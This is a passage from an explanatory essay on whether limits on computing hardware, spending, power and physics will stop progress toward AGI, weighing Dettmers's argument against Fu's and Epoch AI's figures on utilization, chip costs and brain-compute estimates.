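Dettmers also sets a higher bar for AGI than most forecasters, because he includes economically meaningful physical work. He expects robots to improve with data much as language models do, but thinks data from the physical world cost too much to collect. He also says many of the remaining jobs for robots, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth automating. Sewing is an odd example, since tens of millions of people make clothes for a living. Someone could accept his whole argument about robots and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)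 in 2027, because a SAR does no physical work.

### Fu's reply and the idle chips

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, replied a week later that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. He also leads work at Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. The company sells AI computing, so it benefits if customers believe more computing is worth buying.

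According to the summary in Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity. Inference, which means running a finished model, often uses less than 10%. Engineers call this share utilization:

utilization = useful calculations per second ÷ the most the chips could do per second

Recent leading models take about 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, uses the rule of thumb that one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% utilization does about 10²¹ FLOP a month. At that rate, 100,000 H100s could finish the training run in a month. At 20% utilization, the same run would take twice as many chips or twice as long. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, raising utilization from 20% to 40% cuts the bill from about $290 million to $145 million.

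Raising chip utilization from 20% to 40% doubles the useful compute from the same hardware, but developers can do this only once. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. At that pace, going from 20% to 40% is equivalent to five months of growth. Even perfect utilization, which no real system achieves, would be equivalent to only a year.

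Some of the idle capacity also comes from the memory problem that Dettmers describes. To produce each token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that a chip serving only a few users does one or two calculations for each byte it reads, though it could do 200 to 300. Two calculations out of a possible 250 is 0.8% utilization. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them, but it still has to read each user's conversation separately. Better kernels can reduce this waste but not eliminate it.

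Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware. The models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and developers had barely begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 new chips. Dettmers's complaint that scaling had brought unimpressive gains in 2025 therefore partly reflected the use of older hardware.

Dettmers and Fu disagree less about whether today's AI is useful. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, and Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind.

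### Did chips stop improving in 2018?

We can check this claim by comparing prices. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip in 2018, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for roughly $10,000. Multiplying by the 16 bits in each number gives a measure that doesn't reward chips just for using smaller numbers:

10¹⁴ × 16 ÷ 10,000 = 1.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar

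By the same measure, Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. That is almost nine times as much, even before adjusting for inflation. Performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Dettmers was therefore wrong about 2018, at least on paper. These figures use each chip's theoretical maximum speed, and memory bandwidth has grown more slowly. Wing VC estimates that between Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and its new Rubin generation, low-precision computing speed rose at least 56-fold but memory bandwidth only 11-fold. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data would gain much less from the new chip than the increase in computing speed suggests.

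Hardware companies have been working to ease the memory limit. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported results from a new index of inference capacity that also counts memory and the links between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in chip sales, but the difference between them suggests that newer systems have a better balance of computing power, memory and links. If memory were an increasingly tight limit on running agents, the capacity to run them should have grown more slowly than computing capacity.

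### What happened to scaling in 2026

The shorter version of Dettmers's forecast, one more year of scaling, runs out in December 2026. The longer version has another year to go.

Lockwood had good reasons to doubt the need for giant supercomputers when he wrote *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026). He had spent a year supporting the training of a massive model, and he recalls that Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train GPT-4's successor and that the result "wasn't very good". OpenAI's pretraining loss had also hardly changed for almost three years.

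The largest training runs may even have stopped growing. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although xAI had released the model in July 2025. Another year of fivefold growth would have brought the largest run to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But companies rarely publish these figures, so larger runs may well exist.

The supply of computing power kept growing quickly. When Dettmers's essay appeared, the largest AI data center had the capacity of about 370,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2024, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that power capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates equal yearly growth of about 3.3-fold in computing and 2.3-fold in power,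 which implies that computing per watt has improved by over 40% a year.

Models also improved, and the plateau that Dettmers expected did not arrive in 2026. The faster progress that began with reasoning models has continued, at about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall sharply in early 2026. These gains do not amount to AGI. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

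Dettmers could reply that much of the progress came from better algorithms, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That would defend his view of scaling but weaken his conclusion about AGI. If algorithms can keep improving AI without much larger training runs, progress would continue after scaling ends.

### Limits that raise the price or cause delay

Dettmers is right that spending cannot keep growing exponentially. But his claim that costs grew only roughly linearly before GPUs stopped improving conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training leading models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. Compute grew fivefold a year, so the amount of compute each dollar bought rose about 1.4-fold a year.

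If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would take an estimated 22 months instead of 17. Progress from scaling would slow but continue, whereas a slowdown in spending would slow it much more.

That slowdown has to come eventually. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. Six more doublings would take that share to about 90%. Epoch AI also found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow, and Epoch AI's study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But investors will at some point want returns.

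Electricity seems less likely to stop the growth. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide and that data centers' power needs roughly double every year. If that continues, US data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry averaged in 2025. Power costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually afford to generate electricity on site. xAI got a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

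Training a leading model could require 10 gigawatts by 2030, which may be more than a single site can supply. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. Companies could spread a training run over several data centers connected by fiber-optic cable, but this adds engineering work and makes moving data harder.

Permits and factories may cause longer delays. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, counted 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction and expected companies to add 50 gigawatts in 2027. It warned that the shortage could move from data centers to chips. By November, it considered a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to US construction for 2028.

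Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects the tightest limit by 2030 to be the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest patterns on chips. According to a summary of his interview for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), this could limit additions to around 200 gigawatts of AI computing a year. That would still be four times the expansion SemiAnalysis expects in 2027.

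Users would first notice shortages through higher prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that demand from AI agents will probably soon make the best models more expensive, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Those users may not lose much, because small models quickly catch up with the previous generation's best. But a SAR that costs far more to run than a human researcher would spread slowly, and the company that built it could afford fewer copies to speed up its own research.

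### How far chips are from the limits of physics

The best-known physical limit on the energy cost of computing comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. In 1961, he argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, the minimum is

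1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Amazon's Trainium 2, a chip that Anthropic uses, does about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Including its share of the server, it draws roughly 800 watts, or 1.2 × 10⁻¹² joules per calculation. That is about 400 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. Each calculation erases many bits, but even if it erases a thousand, the chip still uses 400,000 times the minimum, so Landauer's limit is not what makes today's chips expensive to run. Engineers won't reach that limit, because real circuits need extra energy to prevent random heat from flipping bits and to send signals along wires.

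The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Comparing it with a chip requires knowing how much computing it does, and estimates vary widely. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵, the figure used in Cotra's forecast, was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

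The range is wide largely because nobody knows how much detail in the brain matters. Suppose each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections carries about one signal a second. If one calculation captures everything important about a signal, the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the chemistry at each connection also matters and takes a thousand calculations per signal to imitate, the figure is 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith also made an estimate by scaling up from parts of the brain that AI can already imitate, such as parts of the visual system. But neuroscientists don't fully know what those parts do or whether the rest of the brain works similarly. AI might also need less computing than either estimate, because it doesn't have to solve problems the way a brain does.

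This table shows what each estimate would mean for Trainium 2 chips running at full speed, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Computing needed (FLOP per second) | Chips | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | A small part of one | 12 watts | 0.1 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.5 | 1.2 kilowatts | 12 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 150 | 120 kilowatts | $12 |
| 10²¹ | 1.5 million | 1.2 gigawatts | $120,000 |

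If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips would use about 60 times as much energy as the brain, but their electricity would still cost far less than a worker's wages. If it takes 10¹⁷ and the chips run at a more realistic 10% utilization, the electricity alone could cost up to $120 an hour, making the AI too expensive for many jobs. If it takes 10²¹, the AI would be too expensive for any ordinary work.

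Yet even 10²¹ FLOP per second is within reach. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵, so Colossus 2 already has a theoretical capacity of about 1.5 × 10²¹. Carlsmith's estimate does not settle whether Colossus 2 has enough memory or could move data around fast enough.

A data center fast enough to run the finished system could still take many years to train it. If a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, it has done about 10²⁶ FLOP by age 30, as much as a recent leading training run. If it does 10²¹ FLOP per second, the total is about 10³⁰ FLOP, which would take Colossus 2 about 21 years at perfect utilization. That would be a severe delay, but a larger data center would shorten it.

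Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not get enough energy from food to support a child with a larger brain. Even if he is right, that limit comes from human digestion and does not apply to a data center.

A shortage of computing power would probably make AGI impossible, and not just expensive or late, only if human-level thinking required far more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. That is hard to believe given Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. With 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. AGI could still need more computing than this figure suggests, because a computer might need many calculations to imitate one event in the brain, and Landauer's limit does not apply to steps that erase nothing. But it is much easier to explain how the brain runs on 20 watts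 if its computing is within reach of machines that people can already build.
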